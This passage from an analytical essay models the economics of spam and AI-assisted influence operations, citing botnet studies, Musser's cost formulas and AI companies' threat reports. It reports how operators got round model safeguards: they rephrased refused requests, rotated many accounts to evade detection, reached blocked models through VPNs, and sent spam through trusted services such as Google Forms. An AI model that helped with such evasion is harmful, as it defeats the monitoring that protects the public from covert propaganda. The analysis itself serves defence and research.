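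The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of Storm. Scaled up, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year, with half going to the spammers. The revenue estimate rests on 28 purchases, so by chance alone the true purchase rate could easily be a third lower or almost 50 percent higher. Even an error of that size would not have made spam profitable at $80 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns.

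Spammers also gained less than the fall in the price of sending suggests. Legitimate mailings drew replies from about 2 percent of recipients, so each reply cost roughly $12. Storm's pharmacy emails drew about 30 visits per million, or $2.64 a visit at the retail price of sending. Even if a visit to a website is worth as much as a reply to a letter, the cost of a response fell less than fivefold, while the cost of a message fell more than 3,000-fold. Filters and people who ignored the email wiped out most of the potential gain from free sending.

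### Filters, blocklists and borrowed reputations

Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists to see how many messages reached an inbox. Gmail let about one pharmacy email in 14,600 into the inbox, Yahoo let in one in 58,000, and Hotmail let in none. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through far more, about one in 760. These rates describe one campaign over a few weeks, but they suggest that most of the people Storm targeted never saw its advertisements.

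Content filters look for text that resembles known spam, so spammers made every message different. A Storm worker filled in a template with random words, names and subject lines. Varying messages this way would have taken a troll farm employee all day, but it cost a spammer almost nothing. Spammers also sent more messages because filters stopped most of them. If a filter halves the number of emails that reach inboxes, it halves revenue, but a spammer with spare capacity can make up the loss by doubling the volume.

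Blocklists limited that capacity. A blocklist is a shared register of internet addresses that have recently sent spam, which mail servers can check before accepting a message. Of the 40,864 workers that reported their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on the list that the researchers monitored. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam. Half of the others were listed within an hour and a half. Delivery rates fell at most mail domains after a worker was listed, although many small domains seemed to have no effective defense.

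Mail providers also judge a sender by its past behavior, so a machine or domain with no record starts at a disadvantage. Spammers now get around this by sending through accounts and services that are already trusted. In the first quarter of 2026, commercial spam came most often from compromised accounts, according to SecurityBrief UK's *VIPRE report says attackers shift to trusted services* (2026), which covers a security company's analysis of 1.8 billion emails. *Spam and phishing in 2025*, from the Russian security software company Kaspersky, describes how spammers use Google Forms, Google's survey tool. The spammer writes the advertisement into a survey, fills it in and enters the victim's address as the respondent's. Google's servers then email the victim a notification, which most filters trust. Kaspersky found spammers doing much the same with OpenAI by putting their message in the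 name of an organization and inviting victims to join it.

Reputation thus limits senders the way a price would. Sending a message is still free, but the sender needs an account or service that mail providers trust, and providers can withdraw that trust.

### Thirteen banks

Some of what spammers relied on was even easier to replace than an infected computer. A new web address could cost under $1, and a virtual server as little as $30 a month. Thousands of companies offered hosting, so a shop owner whose server was taken down just moved to another company. Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the business with the fewest substitutes.

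From August to October 2010, researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam, visited the sites, and sorted those selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software by affiliate program. They then made more than 100 purchases and received transaction details for 76 of them. Only 13 banks had collected the money. When the researchers weighted the programs by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods, and Azerigazbank alone handled over 60 percent.

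Domain registration was also concentrated, and one Russian registrar, NauNet, had issued almost 40 percent of the addresses in the spam. But a seller could change registrars cheaply and quickly. Changing banks was harder, because few banks would knowingly accept such customers and a normal merchant account took days or weeks to open. Middlemen could provide an account faster, but the researchers found none that would do it in less than five days, and these firms held back part of the seller's money in case of trouble. Sellers also had little choice of card network, since only Visa and Mastercard reached enough customers in Western countries.

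Levchenko and colleagues inferred from this that payment was the best place to intervene. They measured how concentrated the banks were and how hard they were to replace, but they did not test what happened when an account was closed. When they placed more orders over the next four months, many programs were still using the same banks, but many others had switched. Programs could replace a bank at some cost, and the case for intervening there depended on how long they would lose sales while looking for another.

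A more recent operation shows what removing a shared supplier can do. In the second half of 2025, the phishing service Tycoon2FA accounted for an average of 15.1 million messages a month. Phishing is fraud that imitates a trusted organization to obtain passwords or payments. After a campaign to disrupt the service, its volume had fallen by 92 percent by the end of June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). That is about 1.2 million messages a month. Tycoon2FA's share of phishing sites that used a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, also fell from 76 percent to 12 percent. Its former customers may have gone to competitors, so the fall in Tycoon2FA's traffic is an upper limit on how much phishing the operation prevented.

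### Who pays for it

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spam costs American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Drawing partly on the work of researchers who had infiltrated botnets, they put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise at around $200 million a year. Society therefore loses about $100 for every dollar spammers and their merchants take in.

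The ratio probably understates the worldwide imbalance because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. It also uses revenue rather than profit. The cost estimate is less certain than the revenue estimate, though, because it depends on the value assigned to people's wasted time, and other authors had often cited a cost of $50 billion. Rao and Reiley add that the cost would be much higher if companies had not invested in anti-spam technology.

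The revenue figure fits the one from Storm reasonably well. At 120 billion messages a day, spammers would send about 44 trillion a year, so $200 million in revenue works out to about $4.60 per million messages. By either estimate, the average spam email earned less than a thousandth of a cent. A cost too small for an ordinary sender to notice would have made most spam unprofitable, which explains the appeal of proposals to charge for email or to make senders' computers solve a puzzle.

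### Free text, steady volume

Kaspersky (2026) reported that spam made up 44.99 percent of global email in 2025, down 2.28 percentage points from the year before, though the share reached 52.87 percent in November. This count includes scams, phishing and malware as well as advertising. Kaspersky also reported a 15 percent rise in malicious and unwanted attachments.

By 2025, language models were writing over half of spam and malicious email, according to researchers from the security company Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago. Their finding is reported in the OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an AI-generated summary. If the cost of writing had been holding spam back, volume should have jumped. But the *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counted 3.8 million attacks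 in 2025, up about 1 percent from 3.76 million in 2024.

Neither series is a clean measure. Spam's share also depends on how much legitimate email people send, and APWG says mail systems increasingly prevent users from forwarding phishing emails to it. Some attacks may also have moved to text messages and chat apps. Still, neither series shows a surge, and one would not expect a surge in a business that had already replaced its writers with templates. Cheaper text could relax a constraint only where people still wrote messages one at a time.

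### The labor that was left

Fraudsters still had to spend time on each victim. Many of the schemes in Kaspersky's report begin with an email or chat message but continue as a conversation. Some scammers used Google Calendar invitations to move companies to WhatsApp to discuss "collaboration." Others posed as representatives of a famous brand, sent forged contracts, and eventually asked the target for a deposit. On dating sites, scammers posing as dates built some rapport before suggesting a play and sending a link to a fake ticket office.

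That cost may explain why some scam emails are so unconvincing. In an advance-fee scam, often called a Nigerian scam, a stranger promises a fortune and then asks for one payment after another to release it. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* treats the scammer as running an imperfect test, where a true positive is a target who eventually pays and a false positive is one who takes up effort but yields nothing. As true positives become rarer, a scammer can profitably pursue a smaller fraction of them.

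An absurd email improves the test by discouraging doubters from replying. Daniel Simons, who wrote about the paper for the *Wall Street Journal*, explains in WNYC Studios' *Why Nigerian Email Scams Work* that scammers need to filter out people who might respond but would never send money. The email is free to send, but handling each reply takes a lot of work, so the scammer wants fewer replies, from people more likely to send money.

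An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a victim who pays loses $2,000 and an average conversation takes $20 worth of the scammer's time. A plausible email draws 1,000 replies, but 995 of those people eventually see through the scam and five pay. An implausible email draws only 100 replies, and four of those people pay.

| Email | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at $1 a conversation |
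|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 5 | −$10,000 | $9,000 |
| Implausible | 100 | 4 | $6,000 | $7,900 |

At $20 a conversation, the scammer earns money only with the implausible email. If a language model could hold the same conversations for $1 each, the plausible email would become the better choice, and the scammer would start ten times as many conversations. The fifth victim, who would have been too sensible to answer the implausible email, would lose $2,000 because the cost of the scammer's time would no longer protect them.

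Here the labor cap applies to conversations instead of messages. Counting emails could therefore miss the most important effect of AI on fraud, because a scammer could send the same number of emails as before and answer many more of the replies. The table assumes that a model persuades as well as a person does. If it persuaded only one of the five victims to pay, the plausible email would bring in $2,000 and leave a profit of just $1,000, and the scammer would do better to keep answering replies to the implausible email personally.

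Herley's argument is a model of what a rational scammer would do, and some scammers may simply write badly. That explanation is weaker now that anyone can produce fluent text for almost nothing, and scammers who still send absurd emails are probably doing so on purpose. In the summer of 2025, Kaspersky saw a wave of messages claiming to be from Jeff Bezos or his former wife MacKenzie Scott and offering strangers large sums of money, which would put off skeptical readers.

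### Where influence operations differ

At the retail price, Storm's 26-day pharmacy campaign would have lost at least $25,000, a good reason for a spammer to stop. The same loss would have been about 0.2 percent of what Project Lakhta spent in 2016. Money is also not the main motive in ideological and government attacks, according to *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT lecture notes on computer security. Defenses that make spam unprofitable would therefore work better against a firm selling fake comments than against a government ministry.

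Blocking payments would work even less well against influence operations than against spam. A spam merchant has to collect money from thousands of strangers, and only a few banks would process those payments. In an influence operation, the money goes from one sponsor to employees and suppliers, and Concord could disguise those payments as software support. The audience never pays, so there is no card network to complain to. A political post also doesn't need a link, phone number or wallet address, which investigators can use to trace a spam message to its sender.

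Recipients mostly agree about spam. Hardly anyone wants a stranger's pill advertisement, so a filter that blocks one angers few people, and users help to train the filter by marking such messages as junk. People disagree about political messages, and many welcome ones that others would call propaganda. A paid commentator and a sincere supporter of the same party could also post identical sentences, in which case a filter that blocked the commentator's post for its wording would block the supporter's as well.

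A platform can judge the account that posted an opinion rather than the opinion itself, using the account's age, history and connections to other accounts. Mail providers score senders' reputations in much the same way, and this is probably the spam defense that transfers best to influence operations. Spammers responded by taking over accounts that already had good records, and influence operators can do the same.

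## How much of the cost AI removes

Troll farms, unlike spammers, still paid people to write, and premise 3 is that AI removes that expense. How much of it AI removes depends mainly on whether someone still reads the model's drafts before posting them.

### The cost of a reviewed draft

In 2023 Musser calculated how much AI saves on short social media posts. A human-written post costs w/L, the hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour, or 44 cents on average.

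Musser thought few operators would let a model post unsupervised, so most of the analysis concerns a mixed arrangement. The model drafts a post, and an employee approves it, edits it lightly or throws it away. The cost then depends on three more quantities:

- α, the reviewing speed-up, is how many times faster an employee can prompt for and check a draft than write a post. If the employee writes 15 posts an hour and α is 6, the same employee gets through 90 drafts.
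- IC is the computing cost of one draft.
- p, the usable rate, is the proportion of a model's outputs that an operator can post after at most a light edit.

Checking one draft costs w/(αL) in wages. Adding the computing cost gives the cost of a draft, and dividing by the usable rate gives the cost of a post that the operator can publish:

(w/(αL) + IC) / p.

Dividing the cost per draft by the share of drafts that pass accounts for the money spent on rejected drafts. When three drafts in four pass, the cost of each published post includes the cost of one and a third drafts.

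The model saves money once this expression falls below w/L. Solving for p gives the break-even usable rate:

p = 1/α + (IC × L)/w.

Musser let α vary from 2 to 10, so 1/α averages 0.20, and the computing term adds about 0.04. The break-even rate is therefore close to 0.25, so a model saves money even if the employee discards nearly three drafts in four. The plausible range is 0.12 to 0.51, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from α. Nobody had measured how fast propagandists review drafts, so Musser borrowed the range for α from studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code.

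Models had probably passed the threshold before Musser wrote. In an earlier experiment that Musser cites, researchers had GPT-3 write 18 articles making the same claims as real propaganda. Sixteen made the intended point, a usable rate of 89 percent, though staying on topic is a lenient standard.

### Ten million posts, three ways

Musser's main example is a campaign of 10 million posts, a scale that a few governments have reached. Musser estimated from the size of the files Twitter released up to December 2021 that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, and accounts linked to Turkey 15 million. Some of these totals include many automated tweets, such as verses of the Quran.

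The table uses the averages of Musser's ranges and a usable rate of 75 percent for the reviewed campaign.

| Who does the work | Drafts | Wages | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write everything | 10 million | $4.4 million | none | $4.4 million |
| A model drafts and people review | 13.3 million | $1.18 million | $160,000 | $1.34 million |
| A model drafts and nobody reviews | 10 million | none | $6,000 to $240,000 | $6,000 to $240,000 |

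Having people review AI drafts instead of writing the posts themselves cuts the cost by about 70 percent, a saving of just over $3 million. Wages and working speeds are very uncertain, so Musser's estimate of this saving ranges from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Removing human review saves at least another $1 million, but if a quarter of the drafts are unusable, 2.5 million bad posts go out.

An operator who would have spent $4.4 million on writing anyway could get about 33 million posts from the reviewed model instead of 10 million, or at least 180 million from the unreviewed model. Few operators could find enough accounts to publish that many.

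### Why the reviewer became the main expense

In the reviewed campaign, each draft costs about 9 cents in employee time and a little over 1 cent in computing, so wages make up 88 percent of the cost.

Musser's computing prices are now out of date. In June 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-4, then its most powerful model, and its rival Cohere charged $15. Tokens are the word fragments AI companies bill by, and Musser assumed 40 per post. The top of Musser's range is ten times the GPT-4 price, to allow for operators who run a model on their own hardware less efficiently than a large company would.

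Ten million posts of 40 tokens come to 400 million tokens, so each dollar in the price per million tokens adds $400 to the total cost. The whole campaign would have cost $24,000 at the GPT-4 price and $800 at the price of the older GPT-3.5, which was 30 times cheaper. Further price cuts can't save much in the reviewed campaign, because even a free model would leave the $1.18 million in wages.

An AI agent that studies its target and plans a reply uses far more tokens than appear in the finished post. A post that took 4,000 tokens would have cost 24 cents at GPT-4's 2023 price, more than half the cost of a human writer. At $1 per million tokens, it would cost less than half a cent. Falling prices therefore matter more for automating the rest of the operation than for writing posts.

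The wage cost depends on how carefully people review. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, an employee spends 40 seconds on each draft, including the time to prompt for it. Spending ten seconds instead would cut wages to 1.5 cents per draft, or about $200,000 for the campaign. But hasty reviewers would let more bad drafts through and reject some that careful editing could fix. Musser notes that for this reason α and p tend to move in opposite directions.

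Most operations would grow much less than the table suggests, because it covers only writing. If writers' pay made up 30 percent of the Internet Research Agency's budget, using a language model with human review would have saved about 21 percent of the total budget, enough to raise output by 26 percent.

### Operators who skip the review

Some operators no longer use a reviewer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh who ran a fake-news operation supporting the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, and boasted in private that "no one knows the news is fake." Each run of a program called "fake_news_3.py" had Claude, Anthropic's model, produce 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. It generated at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts in total.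 Other software turned the stories into videos and scheduled them for upload to YouTube.

Most of the labor in this case went into writing the programs, which the operator had to do only once. After that, each new batch took almost no human time. Anthropic found no evidence that the content reached an audience beyond the accounts that carried it.

Some operations also published mistakes that a reviewer would have caught easily, which suggests that nobody was checking. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review of known campaigns by the research company Graphika, found fake news sites with AI prompts left in headlines and articles. The sites belonged to CopyCop, an operation that set up more than 200 sites in 2025 and is linked to the Moscow think tank that financed John Mark Dougan. A Chinese network that Graphika calls Falsos Amigos republished articles from the state broadcaster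 CGTN under other names but left the CGTN logo on some pictures.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that AI has made campaigns faster and larger while their quality has stayed low, and that earlier fears of sophisticated AI propaganda were largely overstated. Operators who publish errors that a reviewer would catch have either decided that a reviewer isn't worth paying for or never considered hiring one, so for them AI may have removed nearly the whole cost of writing. The review dates from November 2025, and newer models probably make fewer of these errors.

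### How much output actually grew

The best measurement comes from DCWeekly.org, which BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed network. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared what the site published before and after its operators adopted AI. The study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Readers found the later articles no less credible or persuasive, according to *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025).

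The site's output doubled, which is much less than the forecast tenfold growth but close to what Musser's figures would predict for an operation that kept its reviewers. If the site's budget stayed the same and money limited its output, the cost of an article must have halved. Using a model and reviewing its output cuts the cost of writing by about 70 percent, so the total would halve if writing had made up roughly 70 percent of it. It is just as plausible that the operators spent more, or that they wanted only twice as many articles. The comparison covers one site, and nobody can observe what it would have published without AI.

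Another measurement suggests the opposite. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracked accounts on X that pushed pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content while hiding who ran them. Between 2024 and 2026 these accounts halved their posting, while the number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The accounts began to behave more like people. They posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if asleep. Pro-Russian accounts also used a median of six languages, up from two, and the share of their original posts with images more than quadrupled.

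Two Six Technologies sells this kind of analysis, and its public summary only outlines the method. Its classifiers had an average precision of 86 percent, so roughly one in seven flagged accounts may have been flagged wrongly. The study covers only X and excludes accounts made to push a single story, the kind Doppelgänger uses, so it would not show a rise in disposable accounts or fake news sites.

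Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that writing costs limited how much these accounts posted. With cheap text and the same number of accounts, the operators could easily have posted more, but they posted less. They seem to have spent the saving on translation and pictures, while slow posting helped the accounts avoid detection. Graphika's finding of cheap content in bulk may hold for websites and video channels, where an operator can publish as much as it likes, but not for persistent accounts on X.

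### Work other than writing

Since 2023, agents have made the larger difference in accounts, targeting and management. The evidence comes mainly from AI companies that caught operators using their products. These companies publish the cases they find notable, and they cannot see anyone who uses another company's model or runs one privately. Their reports show what operators can now delegate, but are a poor guide to how often they do so.

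According to Anthropic, the Istanbul technology company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri used Claude to build and run a platform aimed at Malaysian voters. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. It "warmed up" each account to make it seem real before use, and regularly renewed its cookies and internet address. The Internet Research Agency had needed an IT department to replace addresses. The platform also used census data and millions of voter records to sort voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty.

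Agents have also taken over conversations. In an operation Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, operators had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. The contacts apparently did not know they were talking to software. Writing a comment takes a person a few minutes, but keeping up a correspondence can take weeks, so the saving per target is probably much larger here than in Musser's example.

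Some operators used Claude to help manage staff. A Russian speaker in Bangui, who ran a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic, had Claude draft employment contracts, job descriptions and a three-strike dismissal procedure. The operator also had Claude score staff articles and asked it which employees to keep and which to fire. People still wrote for the station, but Claude did some of their supervisor's work.

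Operators also save reviewing time by writing down the reviewer's rules for their agents. Several of the operations in Anthropic's report gave their agents permanent files with lists of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. An operation directed from the United Arab Emirates reused one mission statement across hundreds of sessions. An editor can now ban a phrase once instead of catching it in draft after draft. This turns part of the reviewing cost, which Musser treats as a cost per draft, into a fixed cost.

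A French digital advertising agency, LKM Company, shows how much a small business can publish this way. It ran about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the sites' stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency often rewrote one real news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and seems to have taken whichever side a client paid for. A freelance writer producing five such articles each working day would have needed about seven years to write them all.

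LKM is the kind of firm that Goldstein and colleagues expected to gain from automation. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Alethea investigator C. Shawn Eib likewise said that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell these services. If so, some of AI's effect will be to add new sellers, which can't be measured from the budgets of existing troll farms.

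The most ambitious plans come from GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents leaked in 2025. According to *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of its targets and generates personas able to withstand scrutiny. They also discuss operations aimed at Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024. The system as described would need hardly any labor, but companies exaggerate what their products can do, and in November 2025 Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had not yet seen convincing evidence of such a campaign. Since then the *New York Times* has reported on Iranian and Chinese campaigns in which AI agents handled every stage, so real campaigns may be getting closer to what GoLaxy planned.

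### Work that people kept

People still approve content even in heavily automated operations. The Iranian exile network had a committee for this, and its correctors passed drafts up to managers. In Kenya, one operator chose the topics, talking points and hashtags, then had Claude write batches of 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous. Russian state media employees used Claude as a junior editor in a newsroom that already had professional editors.

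People also did most of the work in the campaigns OpenAI considers the most serious it has reported. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one. OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, its first ratings that high, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

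The Russian operators set up a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, and recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that much of what the center published was the researchers' own work. The operators used ChatGPT for other jobs, including forging supposedly leaked documents. The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

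A hundred articles is a few months' work for one writer, so saving that labor can't have mattered much to the Iranian operators. They may have gained more from fluent English or from being able to keep seven bylines distinct.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published that August, describes a similar division of labor. Russian accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel. The institute's website relied on copied academic work, and a Slavic-language speaker seems to have written some of the rest before it was machine-translated. ChatGPT produced only the promotional posts that sent readers to the site, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

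Institutions may also be slow to cut staff even when they could. Musser points out that a department whose standing depends on its head count has a reason to avoid automation, and that propagandists may settle for a method that works instead of looking for the cheapest one. A language model would also have saved little in Zhanggong, where officials posted as part of their jobs.

### Costs that AI companies can impose

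An AI company can make its model more expensive to misuse by monitoring customers and closing the accounts of propagandists. Musser supposes that each draft carries a chance λ of detection, and that each detection costs the operator P, the half hour to two hours an employee needs to open a new account and resume work. P averages $6.84. The cost of a usable post is then

(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) / p.

Applied to the reviewed campaign of 10 million posts, with its 13.3 million drafts, the formula gives these results:

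| Chance of detection per draft | Accounts closed | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 13,000 | $91,000 |
| 1 percent | 133,000 | $910,000 |
| 3.4 percent | 450,000 | $3.1 million, the whole saving |

If the AI company detects fewer than 0.1 percent of an operator's drafts, monitoring is only a nuisance. Somewhere between 1 and 10 percent, depending on how good the model is, it cancels the saving over human writers. In Musser's simulations, deterring this campaign takes a detection rate of about 4 percent, or one in every 25 drafts. Requests for political posts often look like ordinary customers' requests for help with a tweet, so a company that closed accounts this readily would probably close many innocent users' accounts too.

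An operator can avoid monitoring by downloading an open model and running it on their own machines, where no company can watch. Suppose 75 percent of the monitored model's drafts are usable and 67.5 percent of the open model's are, nine tenths as many. With the open model, the operator would have to review more bad drafts, at an extra cost of about $150,000 over the campaign. Monitoring can't add more than that to the operator's costs, because the operator would switch to the open model. Musser puts this ceiling under $250,000 for any pair of models with this gap, provided that more than half of each model's drafts are usable, and a detection rate of about 0.2 percent is enough to reach the ceiling.

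Musser's later sensitivity analysis gives a much higher ceiling of $740,000 for models with usable rates of 75 and 70 percent. That doesn't fit, because a smaller gap in quality should make switching cheaper. Musser's formula gives about $96,000 with average inputs. With either ceiling, monitoring costs the operator less than hiring writers.

Real operators behave somewhat as the formula assumes. The Bangladeshi operator went through 29 Claude accounts to get around limits and detection. Even if a ban had caused every change of account, the detection rate would have been below 1 percent, with more than 100 outputs per ban, and the operation continued. Others spread their work over several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly used more than one model, and OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came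 back after a ban and made some of its videos with other companies' tools.

Yet many operators still chose the monitored models. Iranian propaganda officials used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, which is blocked in Iran, when they could have downloaded an open model. The gap in quality may be larger than the nine-tenths figure implies, especially for agents that run whole workflows, or propagandists may prefer whatever is easiest to start using, as Musser suggests. In either case, monitoring would cost them more than Musser's ceiling.

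Companies can also train models to refuse, which lowers the usable rate. Anthropic's report describes mixed results. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, the operator rephrased refused requests in milder language and kept building.

Monitoring does more damage to an operation by exposing it than by closing its accounts, and Musser's P leaves out the damage from exposure. A company that hosts the model has a record of the operation's work, which can expose it much as talkative staff once did. Anthropic traced LKM's 70 seemingly independent sites to a single operator account. The Iranian officials who hid their location with VPNs repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude.

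Operators also use AI models for office paperwork. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians in OpenAI's October case used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that used ChatGPT to polish its work reports, which revealed how its members tried to avoid detection. The chief accountant's budgets similarly exposed Project Lakhta, but investigators had to obtain those from the organization itself.

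An AI company may also see an operation earlier than anyone else, since planning and drafting come before publication. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they built an audience. An AI company loses this early view when an operation runs an open model on its own hardware. GoLaxy's platform works with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). The public learned of GoLaxy's plans only because somebody leaked its documents.

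## The costs that remain: accounts, reach and detection

When a model writes a post for a fraction of a cent, most of an operator's remaining costs are for accounts, hosting and paid promotion, which fall under k in the labor-cap formula. Premise 4 is that none of these costs becomes the new limit. Operators can buy accounts, fake likes, advertisements and newspaper articles, and researchers and journalists have collected many of the prices.

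### The market for phone codes

Most platforms text a code to anyone opening an account, to confirm that a person is signing up. Vendors get around this check by keeping thousands of SIM cards, receiving the code on one of them, and selling the code to whoever wants the account.

A vendor can use one SIM card to sell verification codes for hundreds of platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* explains that vendors recover the cost of the card by selling codes for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the rest. A hypothetical $3 card that yields 60 codes adds 5 cents to the cost of each. Codes can therefore sell for much less than a card, but a more expensive card raises the cost of every code.

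Some vendors use virtual numbers, which telecom companies rent out cheaply in bulk for business messaging. These numbers often carry data that identifies the company behind them, and many platforms reject them. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. If both charged the average American price of 26 cents per attempt, whether or not the code worked, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and at most 29 cents from the second.

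In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues analyzed a year of these prices, up to July 2025. The data come from their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers more than 500 platforms in nearly every country. They identified 17 vendors and shortlisted the ten with the most web traffic. Software collects asking prices and stock from four or five of the ten, and the others are held in reserve. According to the index's *Methodology*, the average gives more weight to prices at which more codes are available.

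The last column of this table uses the cheapest of Musser's 2023 estimates for unreviewed AI text, 0.06 cents a post.

| Country | One verification | 10,000 verifications | Posts a model could write for the price of one verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 | 8,200 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 | 5,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 | 430 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 | 170 |
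| Russia | $0.08 | $800 | 130 |

Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification.

Suppose 10,000 accounts each post 20 times a day for 30 days, six million posts in total. At Musser's 44 cents each, people would charge $2.64 million to write them, and even Japanese verifications for the accounts would add less than 2 percent. A model would write them without human review for $3,600. British verifications would still cost less than the text, but Japanese ones would cost almost 14 times as much as the text.

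However, an operator rarely has to pay the Japanese price, because a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about Japanese politics and most readers would not notice. On WhatsApp and Telegram, accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so operators need local ones. Accounts on those two platforms are also among the most expensive, averaging $1.02 for WhatsApp and 89 cents for Telegram, compared with 10 cents for X and Instagram and 11 cents for TikTok.

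The researchers also looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found average rises of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, but no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They suspect that influence operations caused the rises. That is plausible, but they could not see who was buying, and scammers or commercial marketers might also be busier before an election.

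The price rises would add only about $1,100 to the cost of 10,000 Telegram accounts and $1,500 to the cost of 10,000 WhatsApp accounts, too little to stop anyone. But they suggest that k varies, whereas the labor-cap formula treats it as constant. If AI encourages many operators to expand at once, they may bid up the price of local phone numbers.

These prices are also a poor guide to what governments pay. State operators often rely on their own infrastructure, although Dek suspects they outsource some work to smaller sellers.

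### Replacing accounts that platforms remove

An account's value to an operation depends on what it can do before the platform removes it. In August 2026 X announced that it had found and removed about 200,000 fake accounts created by Chinese operators, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. About 200 of them had posted against American data centers. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) points out that X did not explain what the others were doing.

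At 10 cents each, verifying 200,000 replacements would cost $20,000, about 1 percent of Project Lakhta's budget for June 2018. The operators may not need to buy any. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese government had 5 to 10 million accounts registered before X restricted sign-ups. Outsiders can't check that figure. If it is right, the takedown removed at most 4 percent of these accounts, and stricter sign-up rules will have little effect on the operators until they have used up the rest.

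A new account is a poor replacement for an old one. In April 2026 Graphika investigated Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation, and traced some of its Facebook accounts to a seller in Bangladesh. Graphika's *#PuppetMaster* gives prices from an associated website. Four new accounts cost 25 cents, while one older account, probably hijacked, cost $1.85, about 30 times as much as a new one. Another batch of older accounts cost only 17 cents each, so age alone does not set the price. At $1.85 each, 200,000 replacements would cost $370,000, assuming a seller had that many.

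The best evidence on removal comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Riga that buys fake engagement almost every year and tracks how platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round. In late 2025 the center paid €252 for likes, comments, shares and views on harmless posts written for the test. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered roughly 99,000 of these interactions, at a quarter of a euro cent each. In 2019 the center had paid €300 for about 54,000, although the mix of interactions was different, according to its report *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*.

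The researchers checked the engagement after four weeks and the accounts after five. They recorded the average price of a ready-made account on three markets. Dividing that price by the share of accounts that survived gives a rough cost for an account that lasts.

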